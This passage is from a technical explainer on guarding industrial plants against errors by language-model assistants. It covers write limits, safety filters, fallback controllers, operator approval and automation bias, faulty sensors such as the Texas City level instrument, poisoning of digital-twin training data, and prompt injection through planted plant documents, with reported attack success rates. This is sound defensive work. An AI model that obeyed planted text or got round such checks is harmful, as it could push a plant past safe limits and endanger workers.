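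The fallback in this study was the last target that the check had accepted, but that target had also drifted. When the model finally proposed returning to the original specification, the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow, so the check blocked the recovery. Software that returns to the "last good setpoint" should therefore use one that a person or an engineering study has approved, such as 10 t/h for the example reactor. It also needs a tested way to return to that setpoint, because a sudden return can itself break a limit.

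Rosenthal also addressed the drift at its source by adding one line to the prompt, after which none of ten runs drifted. This is a good reason to write prompts carefully, but it does not make the prompt a limit on what the assistant can change. Even if one run in four still drifted, ten clean runs would happen about 6% of the time.

Limits can also be too tight. The column's purity target for the light product was 99%, which was also the maximum the engineering limits allowed, so any overshoot counted as a violation. This overlap accounted for 534 of the 590 proposals that the check blocked in the main test. In one operating condition, the check rejected the column's normal specification on the first decision, and all 50 runs ended there because there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on. Engineers would be tempted to switch off a check that blocks normal operation.

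### Safety filters

Write limits pass a proposal or block it. A safety filter instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the plant inside its operating envelope. A simple filter for the example reactor could allow each step to use at most a tenth of the remaining temperature margin:

$$350 - T_{k+1} \;\ge\; 0.9\,(350 - T_k)$$

Here $T_k$ is the present temperature and $T_{k+1}$ is the temperature after the next step. At 340 K the margin is 10 K, so the next step can raise the temperature by at most 1 K. If the assistant requests 345 K, the filter lowers the request to 341 K, but a request for 340.5 K passes unchanged. At 341 K the margin is 9 K, so the next step can go to 341.9 K. After ten steps the temperature is at most 346.5 K, and it never reaches 350 K. A fixed limit of 1 K per step would allow it to reach 350 K on the tenth step.

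The filter slows the assistant's changes but does not block its target. If the assistant keeps requesting 345 K, it gets there on the seventh step. Because the filter is built only around the 350 K limit, it cannot determine whether 345 K is a sensible temperature for the product.

Control engineers call the margin, $350 - T$, a control barrier function if some available action can always satisfy the inequality. In a reactor that condition is hard to guarantee, because the cooling can run out. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) deals with this by planning a way back before it allows a step. At each step the filter solves

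$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

The requested action is $u_{\text{req}}$, and the filter will carry out $u_0$. The remaining actions, $u_1$ to $u_{N-1}$, are a backup plan. The model $f$ predicts the plant's state $x_i$ at each step. The predicted states must stay in the operating envelope $\mathbb{X}$, and the actions must stay within the range $\mathbb{U}$ that the valves and pumps can deliver. The plan must end in a safe set $\mathcal{S}$, a group of states in which a simple, known controller can keep the plant indefinitely. For the reactor, $\mathcal{S}$ might be temperatures within 1 K of 340 K, with a feed of 10 t/h and the coolant valve partly closed.

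The filter passes a requested action unchanged if the plant can still return to the safe set afterward. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that allows a return. For example, it could allow a feed of 12 t/h for a few minutes if the plan then returned the feed to 10 t/h before the temperature left the envelope. If the solver cannot find a new plan, the filter follows the rest of the previous plan, which already ends in the safe set.

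According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, this method guarantees that the plant stays within its limits as long as some controller can keep it in the safe set. The guarantee applies to the plant that the equations describe, and it can fail on the real reactor.

The filter's model of the plant can be wrong. If it assumes a clean jacket when the jacket is fouled, the filter reduces a request for 14 t/h only to 13.3 t/h, well above the 11.2 t/h that the jacket can support. Because a filter makes the smallest correction, it tends to leave the plant on the edge of the modelled envelope whenever the assistant requests a setting outside it. Engineers can lower that edge to 10.67 t/h by using the lowest plausible $UA$, as they can for a rollout.

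The cooling can also saturate, meaning the coolant valve is fully open. The temperature filter above relies on the loop being able to hold any setpoint the filter passes. In the fouled reactor at 11.5 t/h, however, the temperature rises even with the setpoint unchanged, and no temperature setpoint will stop it.

A disturbance such as warmer cooling water can also push a plant into a state where the filter's optimisation has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the predictive filter to steer the plant back within its limits after a violation. When cooling is already at its maximum, such a filter would help only if it could change the feed.

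Rate limits can delay a feed cut at such a moment. Under a limit of 5% an hour, going from 11.5 t/h back to 10 t/h would take three hourly steps, and the fouled reactor may not stay safe that long. The limits should therefore be stricter in the dangerous direction. The assistant or an operator could cut the feed at any speed but raise it only slowly. Temperature setpoints need a floor as well as a ceiling, because a reactor that runs too cold can accumulate unreacted material, as happened at the British dye factory in 1996.

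### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another approach keeps a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one that nobody can prove safe. This is called the Simplex architecture, and the wider family of methods is called runtime assurance. The complex controller runs the plant as long as a monitor finds that the simple one could still recover the plant. Otherwise, the simple one takes over. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes a version in which the software simulates a fixed backup controller from the state the next action would produce, and switches to the backup at once if the simulation breaks a limit.

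On the example reactor, the trusted controller could be the existing PID loops with the feed at 10 t/h. The monitor could be a single rule that hands control to them when the jacket temperature falls below 302 K. On the fouled reactor, the first 5% feed increase leaves the jacket at 302.5 K. The second takes it below 302 K, so the rule triggers and the feed returns to 10 t/h while the valve still has a little travel left. The rule doesn't use $UA$, so it works even though the twin is wrong, but it requires a working jacket temperature sensor.

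The trusted controller is safe only in the conditions its designers considered. If fouling lowered the real $UA$ to 37.5 kW/K, the reactor would have no spare cooling even at 10 t/h, and the controller would have to fall back to a lower feed. Engineers also have to decide how the assistant gets control back. If it resumes as soon as the jacket warms up, the plant can switch back and forth between the two controllers, so it is safer to require a person to return control.

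Rosenthal's results support a design in which a conventional controller runs the plant by default and the assistant handles occasional planned changes. When the column had to recover from a disturbance, the language model's typical worst-case error was ten times that of a conventional MPC controller. The model's error was about a third of the MPC controller's when the column had to reach a target far from its starting point. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one independent researcher's tests on one simulated column. When he repeated the planned changes with a second language model, only 33 of 800 runs finished.

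### Fixed logic between language-model agents

Some designs use several language models, each responsible for one part of the plant, and their proposals can conflict. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) assign one language-model agent to each control loop and use selectors to settle the conflicts. Selectors, which plants have long used, are small blocks of fixed logic that receive several requested values and pass on the lowest or the highest.

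In the example reactor, one agent could manage production and request a feed of 12 t/h, while a second manages cooling and requests 11 t/h to keep some travel in the coolant valve. A MIN selector passes on the lower request, 11 t/h. It still passes on 11 t/h if the production agent requests 50 t/h or gives more reasons for a higher feed. Nogueira and Skogestad conclude that the logic resolves every conflict between constraints in the same way regardless of what the models write.

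The selector is guaranteed to resolve a conflict between the two agents' requests, but the requests can be wrong. If the cooling agent overlooks the fouling and requests 13 t/h, the selector passes on the production agent's 12 t/h, which the fouled jacket cannot support. It would be safer to have a conventional controller calculate the cooling request from the measured valve position and to use a language model only for the production request. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried replacing the fixed logic with a second language model that runs on a slower schedule. In that variant, the rules no longer decide the outcome on their own.

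The design was tested over four days on the ventilation of a simulated dairy barn. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ran on a single consumer graphics card and made a decision every five minutes. Each decision came with a readable explanation, which helps with audits. A barn that gets too warm is a far milder hazard than a runaway reaction, so the result is evidence that the structure works but little evidence of how often the agents would supply a bad number in a chemical plant.

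### Keeping the safety system out of reach

If the write limits, the filter and the trusted controller all fail, the safety instrumented system cuts off the reactor's feed at 350 K. The assistant must not be able to change this system. Raising the trip point to 360 K or bypassing the trip, as technicians do while they test a sensor, would remove the protection when a bad proposal made it necessary. CISA and its partner agencies list such bypasses among the risks of AI in operational technology. The assistant may read the trip point, because it needs that value, but the safety system should accept no commands from the assistant or from any software that the assistant can reconfigure.

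Safety engineers count the trip system as a protection layer, a safeguard that works independently of the cause of a hazard and of the other safeguards. If the assistant could both cause overheating and disable the trip, the trip would no longer be independent. Likewise, if the write limits and the filter run on one server and rely on one temperature reading, a single fault can defeat both, so they count as one layer at most.

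Keeping the safety system out of reach is necessary, but the assistant can still make the plant more dangerous by making the system act more often. Every time the reactor reaches 350 K, it places a demand on the safety system. Let $\lambda$ be the number of demands a year and $p$ the probability that the system fails when a demand comes. The accident frequency is then approximately

$$f = \lambda \times p$$

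Suppose a reactor's safety system fails on 1% of demands. With one demand every ten years, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. If the assistant causes one more demand a year, that adds 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, for a total of 0.011, or about one in 90 years. The risk is 11 times as high, although the assistant did not change the safety system and its reliability is the same.

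The figure of one demand in ten years usually depends on other layers. In the example, the cooling might fail once a year, and operators might respond to the alarm in time nine times out of ten. Only one failure in ten then reaches the safety system:

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ accidents a year}$$

If the assistant causes one more upset a year and the operators respond just as well, the total doubles to 0.002 accidents a year. But an operator may ask the assistant what the alarm means, and the assistant may repeat the mistake that caused the upset. If its explanation always led the operator to ignore the alarm, every upset it caused would reach the safety system, and the assistant would add 0.01 accidents a year instead of 0.001.

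Engineers can also use this arithmetic to set a target. Suppose they are willing to let the assistant add a tenth of the original risk, or 0.0001 accidents a year. If the safety system fails 1% of the time, the assistant can cause at most one demand on it every 100 years. If software carries out ten of the assistant's changes a day, or 3,650 a year, no more than about one change in 365,000 may drive the reactor to 350 K. In the earlier example, the model's proposals were safe 70% of the time, the validator passed 2% of unsafe ones, and an unsafe change got through on about one request in 110. The write limits, the filter and the trusted controller would have to stop all but about one in 3,300 of those unsafe changes before the temperature reached 350 K.

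## When a human operator must approve each proposal

An operator who must approve each proposal may catch an error that the validator and the write limits miss, because operators know things that are not recorded in any software. Whether they do depends on what the approval screen shows and how carefully they check advice that is usually right.

### What the operator has to check

Suppose the assistant proposes raising the feed from 10 to 12 t/h in four steps, and the digital twin forecasts a steady temperature of 340 K. The operator has five things to check before approving it.

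| Check | Question | What a careful operator would find |
|---|---|---|
| State | Is the reactor in the condition the twin assumes? | The jacket is at 304.3 K, and the twin expects 310.0 K |
| Units | Is 12 in tonnes or cubic metres an hour? | The controller works in tonnes, and 12 t/h is 15 m³/h |
| Constraints | Is there enough cooling? | The change needs 1,800 kW, and the fouled jacket could remove 1,680 kW when the rollout started |
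| Side effects | What else has to cope with the change? | The spare coolant pump is out for repair |
| Timing | Is the rollout still valid? | The cooling water has warmed by 2 K since then, so the jacket can now remove only 1,596 kW |

An operator cannot answer these questions from a screen that shows only the forecast temperature, because the jacket reading is on another display and the pump repair is in the maintenance records.

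An experiment at Brigham Young University shows how little information a reviewer may have when approving a proposal. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues connected a language model to a model predictive control (MPC) program that controls a two-heater teaching board, the same kind that Vyas and Mercangöz used. The operator types a request in ordinary words, and the language model turns it into JSON commands that change the program's tuning. A short script extracts the commands and asks the operator for "y" or "n". If the operator enters "y", the software sends the commands to the controller.

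In one run the operator asked for the first temperature to reach its setpoint faster and the second more slowly. The model cut a parameter called CV.TAU from 30 to 5 seconds for the first heater and raised it to 60 for the second. The first temperature rose quickly and overshot by about 3 °C. A reviewer would have needed to know what CV.TAU does, and that 5 seconds is short for this equipment, to foresee the overshoot. When the operator asked for no overshoot, the model returned one useful change along with several commands that left other parameters at their default values, and the reviewer has to read those too.

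The operator also asked the system to keep a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and a heater between 20% and 70%. The model wrote four commands, and the software applied them all. The MPC program treats heater limits as hard, so it cannot break them, but it treats these temperature limits as soft, so it can cross them at a penalty. The heater stayed within its range, while the temperature briefly went above 42 °C. The operator had asked for a firm upper limit but approved one that the program could exceed. On the example reactor, the same mistake would let the optimiser exceed a 350 K limit if doing so raised production enough.

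Pershing and colleagues intend the system for operators who are not experts in tuning MPC, but judging its commands requires that expertise. They write that the human in the loop ensured the operator validated every change. However, they report no trial with plant operators and no case of a reviewer refusing a command, so the experiment shows that the approval step runs but doesn't show that it catches errors.

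### How much time approval takes

Twelve proposals an hour is a realistic rate, since the language model in Rosenthal's distillation study proposed new targets every five minutes. An operator who spends four minutes on each proposal has 48 seconds for each of the five checks. At that rate, checking takes 48 minutes of every hour and leaves 12 for everything else, including alarms.

If an operator receives 12 proposals an hour and needs 4 minutes to make five checks on each, reviewing them takes 48 minutes. If alarms take another 20 minutes, the operator has 68 minutes of work to do in 60. The easiest way to keep up is to check less, spending 3 minutes 20 seconds on each proposal. If alarms take 40 minutes, each proposal gets 100 seconds, or 20 seconds per check.

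Delays build up even in a quiet hour. If proposals arrive at random times instead of every five minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

$$W = \frac{\rho\,S}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{0.8 \times 4}{2 \times 0.2} = 8 \text{ minutes}$$

where $S$ is the review time of four minutes and $\rho$ is the 80% of the hour that reviews take up. The average proposal would then be 12 minutes old when the operator finished checking it. At a feed of 12 t/h, the fouled reactor could go from 340 K to 350 K in about 15 minutes, so a proposal to cut the feed might arrive nearly too late.

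*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, which degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The most direct remedy is to send the operator fewer proposals. At four minutes each, four proposals an hour would take 16 minutes to review. The software could hold back any change whose predicted benefit is too small to justify the review time.

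### Automation bias and loss of skill

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose the skill of manual control without practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. An operator who approves a setpoint based on a rollout is in this position, since nobody can solve the reactor's equations in their head.

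Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission). On the example reactor, approving 12 t/h would be an error of commission. Failing to notice the almost fully open coolant valve because the assistant has not mentioned it would be an error of omission. Operators can also lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of the plant's current state and where it is heading.

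A more accurate adviser can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better language model may therefore make fewer bad proposals while operators approve a larger share of them. Suppose 5% of one model's proposals are bad and operators approve 40% of those, so 2% of all proposals are bad and approved. If only 1% of a better model's proposals are bad but operators approve 60% of those, the figure is 0.6%. The plant is still safer, but approved bad proposals fall by 70% while bad proposals fall by 80%.

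The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An approval screen with a one-click "yes" and a form to fill in for "no" likewise makes rejecting a proposal more work than approving it.

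### Experiments with simulated plants

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how often people accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other variables in range much as a plant's control loops do. One group of 14 handled faults unaided. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed actions to take, and the most automated version carried out the actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers warned all the aided participants that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

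When the aid's diagnoses were right, the aided groups identified nearly 100% of the faults, against 91% for the unaided group. They also worked faster, and workload fell most in the group with the most automated aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided participants accepted it. Acceptance ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the aid, a difference that could be due to chance. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 participants diagnosed the same fault correctly.

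Of the 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent less time on each one than the participants who caught the mistake. A log showing that an operator opened the right trends before approving a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked it.

If plant operators behaved like these students, approval would stop 57% of bad proposals. In the earlier example, an unsafe change passed the validator on about one request in 110, and approval would reduce that to about one in 260. Safety calculations often assume a higher success rate for operators, such as the nine in ten alarms answered in time in the earlier example. The students saw one wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones, so the rate for experienced operators could be higher or lower.

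Manzey and colleagues also tested participants after removing the aid. Those whose aid had carried out the actions controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than at the start of the experiment, while the other aided groups had improved with practice. This decline appeared after only two hours with the aid. The experiment cannot show how much skill operators would lose over months.

The type of advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots aids for handling icing. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse than with no aid, and the drop in performance was larger when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing. An assistant that reports "the jacket is 5.7 K colder than expected" may therefore be safer than one that proposes a new setpoint, although the life-support experiment found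 no such difference.

### The case for an adviser

Unaided operators make mistakes too. They face alarm floods, and a fault may occur so rarely that nobody on shift has ever handled it. The life-support results allow a rough estimate of how good an adviser has to be. If aided people are right almost every time when the aid is right and 57% of the time when it is wrong, and unaided people are right 91% of the time, the aid reduces total errors whenever its accuracy $r$ satisfies

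$$r + 0.57\,(1-r) > 0.91$$

which means an accuracy above about 79%. This treats every error as equally serious, and people would probably check more carefully if the aid were wrong one time in five. Even so, automation bias alone is a poor reason to refuse advice. A plant has to compare the errors that advice prevents with the errors it causes.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handled three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. For 25 of the volunteers, a suggestion box named the cause and the next step. The suggestions came from a probabilistic model and a reinforcement-learning program, not a language model. In the two simpler faults, the average time to the first correct action was 107 seconds with suggestions and 276 without for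 one, and 63 seconds with suggestions and 267 without for the other.

Participants with the suggestion box scored lower on questions asked during the runs about the plant's state, which suggests they understood the situation less well. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the system reduced cognitive workload, but overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration was clearly lower with the suggestion box. They recommend that operators follow such advice when time is short and use the ordinary procedures otherwise.

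Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same simulator to separate the effect of AI advice from that of simpler improvements. They divided 92 participants into four groups. The first had the basic control room, the second also had prioritised alarms, the third had those alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice. In the two simpler faults, the group with AI advice recovered faster and performed better than the group with on-screen procedures but no AI advice.

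The hardest fault put the reactor at risk of overheating during an alarm flood. In that scenario, the AI advice had no significant effect except that participants acknowledged more alarms. When the alarms were prioritised, fewer participants let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. The advice therefore showed the least benefit in the situation its supporters mention most often, although a study with about 21 people per group could miss a moderate benefit. The two formaldehyde studies share researchers and scenarios, and probably some participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

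### Language models as advisers

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether plant operators catch wrong advice from a language model. The closest study is *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), in which 85 people with varying domain knowledge and AI literacy consulted a language model about a building's energy use. The researchers mainly analysed the length of the conversations and the reasoning in them. They expected people with little domain knowledge to rely heavily on the model's answers and end the conversation early, and people who knew the subject to question the model for longer.

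*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected a language model to live sensor data and a digital twin of a heated fluid loop. The model flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, and correctly classified an 11 °C temperature rise as acceptable. An assistant that detects a faulty sensor would help a busy operator. But this was a case study of the model's answers, so it provides little evidence about what operators do when the model is wrong.

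Unlike the older aids, language models can explain any proposal fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that these explanations make the advice more credible, and cites research showing that people are most likely to skip checking when their mental load is high. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises experiments on AI-assisted decisions, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. None of the control-room experiments above tested explanations separately, so the effect of explanations on plant operators is uncertain.

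For the example reactor, the assistant could explain that "the cooling has 200 kW in reserve", which sounds reassuring but takes a calculation to check. It could instead write "the twin expects the jacket at 310.0 K, compare sensor", followed by the sensor's tag. The operator could check that in seconds and would find that the sensor reads 304.3 K. Engineers can require the assistant to base its explanations on readings that operators can check this easily.

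### Approval screens that support a real check

A screen can show how uncertain the twin is. With the earlier range for $UA$, the jacket can remove between 1,600 and 2,000 kW. If a proposal needs 1,800 kW, the operator can see that it falls in the middle of that range and that the jacket may not be able to remove enough heat. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a related rule in the formaldehyde simulator. The reinforcement-learning program calculates an exact setting, but the operator sees it only if it falls within an interval from a separate probabilistic model. Otherwise the screen shows the interval alone.

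The software can also ask for the operator's own estimate before showing the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. For example, the software might ask what jacket temperature the operator expects at 11 t/h. An operator who has read 304.3 K on the sensor will probably estimate a temperature near 300 K, the coldest the jacket can get, and will then be wary of a 307 K forecast.

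Asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the assistant's proposal does not remove the risk that they will accept a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to match the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

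Plant staff can also measure how often operators catch bad proposals by inserting some deliberately. At ten requests a day, if one request in 110 produces an unsafe proposal that gets through the validator, the operator would see one about every eleven days. Collecting 20 would take more than seven months, and staff might not recognise the ones that operators approved. Inserting one a day gives 20 results in three weeks. If operators catch 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The write layer has to discard every inserted proposal, even if the operator approves it.

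The deliberate errors used to test operators should resemble the errors that plant staff worry about. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a process simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training watched more carefully for faults that the aid failed to report, but they accepted wrong diagnoses just as often as those who had only been told that failures might occur. To make operators careful about units and fouling, the tests should include proposals with wrong units and proposals that wrongly assume a clean jacket.

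An approval screen can make it as easy to refuse a proposal as to accept it. OperAItor already simulates doing nothing alongside each candidate action, and a screen could show the two forecasts side by side, with buttons of the same size and no default. For a proposed increase in feed from 10 to 12 t/h, the operator would see that 10 t/h is certain, while 12 t/h may exceed the cooling capacity. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the controller can also modify a recommendation. A plant operator could likewise accept 10.5 t/h instead of 12. These choices mean little if managers judge operators by how many proposals they process, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not harm a person's career.

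## Faulty readings, planted instructions and network access

An operator who approves a feed increase usually relies on the same readings as the assistant, the digital twin and the validator. If a reading is wrong, the assistant can propose an unsafe change and the twin, the validator and the operator can all pass it. If 1% of bad proposals rest on a false reading that misleads every check, at least 1% of bad proposals will get through, however good the checks are otherwise.

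In the example reactor, suppose the temperature sensor reads 5 K too low. The controller holds the reading at 340 K, so the contents are really at 345 K and half the margin to 350 K is gone. The error also hides the fouling. The jacket is now at 309.3 K and the twin predicts 310.0 K, so the gap that a careful operator could see has shrunk from 5.7 K to 0.7 K.

A better validator does not solve this problem. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. For example, setting a machine's speed to 100 RPM is safe when its light curtain (a beam that detects a person reaching in) is clear and unsafe when it is blocked. They wrote 15 commands, each with two machine states that required opposite verdicts. None of the four models could reliably tell the two cases apart without being given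 the state. When given it, the best model judged both cases correctly for 13 of the 15 commands.

Taukoor and colleagues then swapped the two states to confirm that the models were using the values. The best model reversed both verdicts for 14 commands. A validator that closely follows the plant's state will therefore also follow a false one. The test is small, and the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves.

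### The Texas City tower

In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what the operators could see.

The tower was 52 m tall, but its level instrument covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom, and technicians had not calibrated it for the density of the liquid at operating temperature. Operators pumped in feed for more than three hours without removing any liquid. Meanwhile, the level reading fell from 97% to 78% of the instrument's range. At 1:04 pm it showed 2.4 m of liquid, but the real level was 48 m. The control-room operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading looked normal.

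The backups had failed too. A separate high-level alarm stayed silent because worn parts had jammed, and the operator took this as confirmation that the level was falling. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unusable for years. A flow meter showed liquid leaving the tower when little or none was.

The refinery had no digital twin, but one that started from the readings at 1:04 pm would have warned of the wrong danger. By then the operator had opened the outlet, and about 46 m³ an hour more was leaving the tower than entering it. The tower holds about 11 m³ per metre of height, so from the indicated level of 2.4 m the twin would have forecast an empty tower in about 35 minutes. Losing the flow from the bottom can damage the furnace tubes, so a validator using this forecast would have favoured a proposal to raise the feed. At 1:14 pm, liquid spilled over the top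 of the tower.

### Checks that use separate evidence

Comparing the level with the flows would have exposed the fault. A mass-balance check calculates

$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - (F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}})\right|$$

where $dV/dt$ is the rate at which the volume of liquid changes according to the level instrument, and $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are the measured flows. If the instruments are right, $r$ is close to zero. Around 10 am, the feed was about 132 m³ an hour and the faulty flow meter showed 27 m³ an hour leaving. Even with that false reading, the level should have been rising by about 9 m an hour, although some liquid would also have gone into pipes and other vessels. The level instrument showed a slow fall. The value of $r$ would have been about 80% of the feed rate, a discrepancy large enough to trigger an alarm within minutes.

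The control system did not make this calculation and showed the flows in and out on separate screens. The UK's Health and Safety Executive had recommended mass-balance summaries after a similar explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

A twin can make this check if it calculates the level from the measured flows and the software reports any gap between that level and the sensor reading. This is a mass-balance check. If the software instead resets the twin's level to the sensor reading every minute, the twin repeats the sensor's error.

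Redundant sensors are another defence. Software can detect a disagreement between two sensors, and with three it can use the middle value. If one reactor sensor reads 340 K and the other two read 345 K, the controller uses 345 K. But three level instruments calibrated from the same outdated data sheet would have agreed on the wrong level at Texas City. Adding an instrument that works on a different principle, such as one that infers the level from the pressure of the liquid, is safer, provided it is in working order. Nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower after a new level instrument failed, and the pressure indicators that could have warned them were out of order.

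A validator for the example reactor should therefore read at least one temperature sensor that neither the assistant nor the twin uses. A heat balance would not replace that sensor, because the coolant carries away 1,500 kW whether the reactor is at 340 K or 345 K.

Engineers also have to record which instrument to trust. In Joo and Kim's air-drying plant, the operating rules give dew-point sensors priority over relative-humidity sensors, which are unreliable below about 5% relative humidity, where the plant mostly operates. An assistant without this rule could base most of its proposals on the less reliable sensors.

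When instruments disagree, the best proposal may be to change nothing until someone has checked them. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a framework for testing industrial assistants. In its example, a model correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling in an exothermic reactor but recommends an action based on a suspect flow reading. The framework rejects such a proposal, however good the diagnosis. It accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. Poor evidence can reduce the assistant's authority but never increase it. The framework is for offline testing and does not authorise changes to a live plant.

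### Altered data

An attacker can cause the same shared failure on purpose. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a demonstration by Saad and colleagues on the digital twin of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. False frequency readings led the system to disconnect customers' loads unnecessarily. The attack needed no access to the AI model, because the twin relied on its sensor readings.

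Altering stored data can have a longer-lasting effect, because engineers fit twins to past records. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on a water-treatment testbed. Their system regularly changes the network addresses of plant equipment to make the plant harder for attackers to map. Before each change, a twin predicts whether it would disturb the process. When an attacker had altered 10% of the historian records used to retrain the twin, it cleared an unsafe action in 78.5% of cases. An independent mass-balance monitor reduced this to 12.1%.

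The unsafe actions were network changes, so the percentages may not carry over to setpoints. The monitor raises an alarm only when the flows and the tank level disagree by more than 0.35 m³ an hour, and a smaller discrepancy can still add up to 8 m³ in a day. An attacker who alters the level and the flows consistently would leave no discrepancy, and Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues did not try to defend against that.

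In the example reactor, altered jacket temperatures could keep the twin's $UA$ at 50 kW/K while the real surface fouls. At a given coolant flow, $UA$ should rise only after someone cleans the jacket, so software can flag any refit that raises it without a matching maintenance record. A fitted $UA$ that stays at 50 kW/K for a year should also raise suspicion if past records show steady fouling.

### Instructions hidden in plant documents

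A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Someone who can write in a log, a manual or a work order can therefore include text that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vyas and colleagues describe it in their tutorial as a credible threat once a model reads plant text.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested attacks that use planted text on six industrial document tasks, including writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They gave five models documents or prompts containing the text, and counted an attack as successful if its effect appeared in the output. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the text was inside the source document and 73.2% when it was at the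 end of the prompt.

Planted text succeeded in 84 to 90% of trials with the three small open models, 55.8% with GPT-4o, and 10.7% with a Claude Sonnet model. Text that supplied a false fact succeeded most often, in 97% of the trials on maintenance work orders, in every trial with GPT-4o, and in 45% with Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false fact looks like an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions looks suspicious.

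These rates are a rough guide. The researchers created the documents themselves, and the paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. No output went to a control system, and most of the models were small or old by 2026. The result for false facts is still concerning because even the most resistant model accepted nearly half of them.

A false fact can mislead an assistant without looking like a command. If a shift note wrongly records that someone cleaned the reactor's jacket last week, the assistant may conclude that a feed of 12 t/h is safe, and an operator who reads the same note may agree. Software that searches documents for suspicious commands would not flag the note. *LogJack* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that read cloud-server logs. Models that recognised crude attacks consistently missed ones that looked like references to official procedures.

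Since no model catches every planted text, the better defence is to check the resulting action against records that an outsider cannot easily change. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of assistants that manage computer networks, recommends checking high-impact actions against trusted change records, maintenance windows and the list of devices in scope. If a record is missing, the system should gather more information or pass the case to a person. For the reactor, software could accept a proposal based on a clean jacket only if the maintenance system shows a matching completed job and the jacket temperature agrees. Limits in the write layer also help, because a planted instruction cannot raise the feed beyond them.

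### When the twin and the plant share an interface

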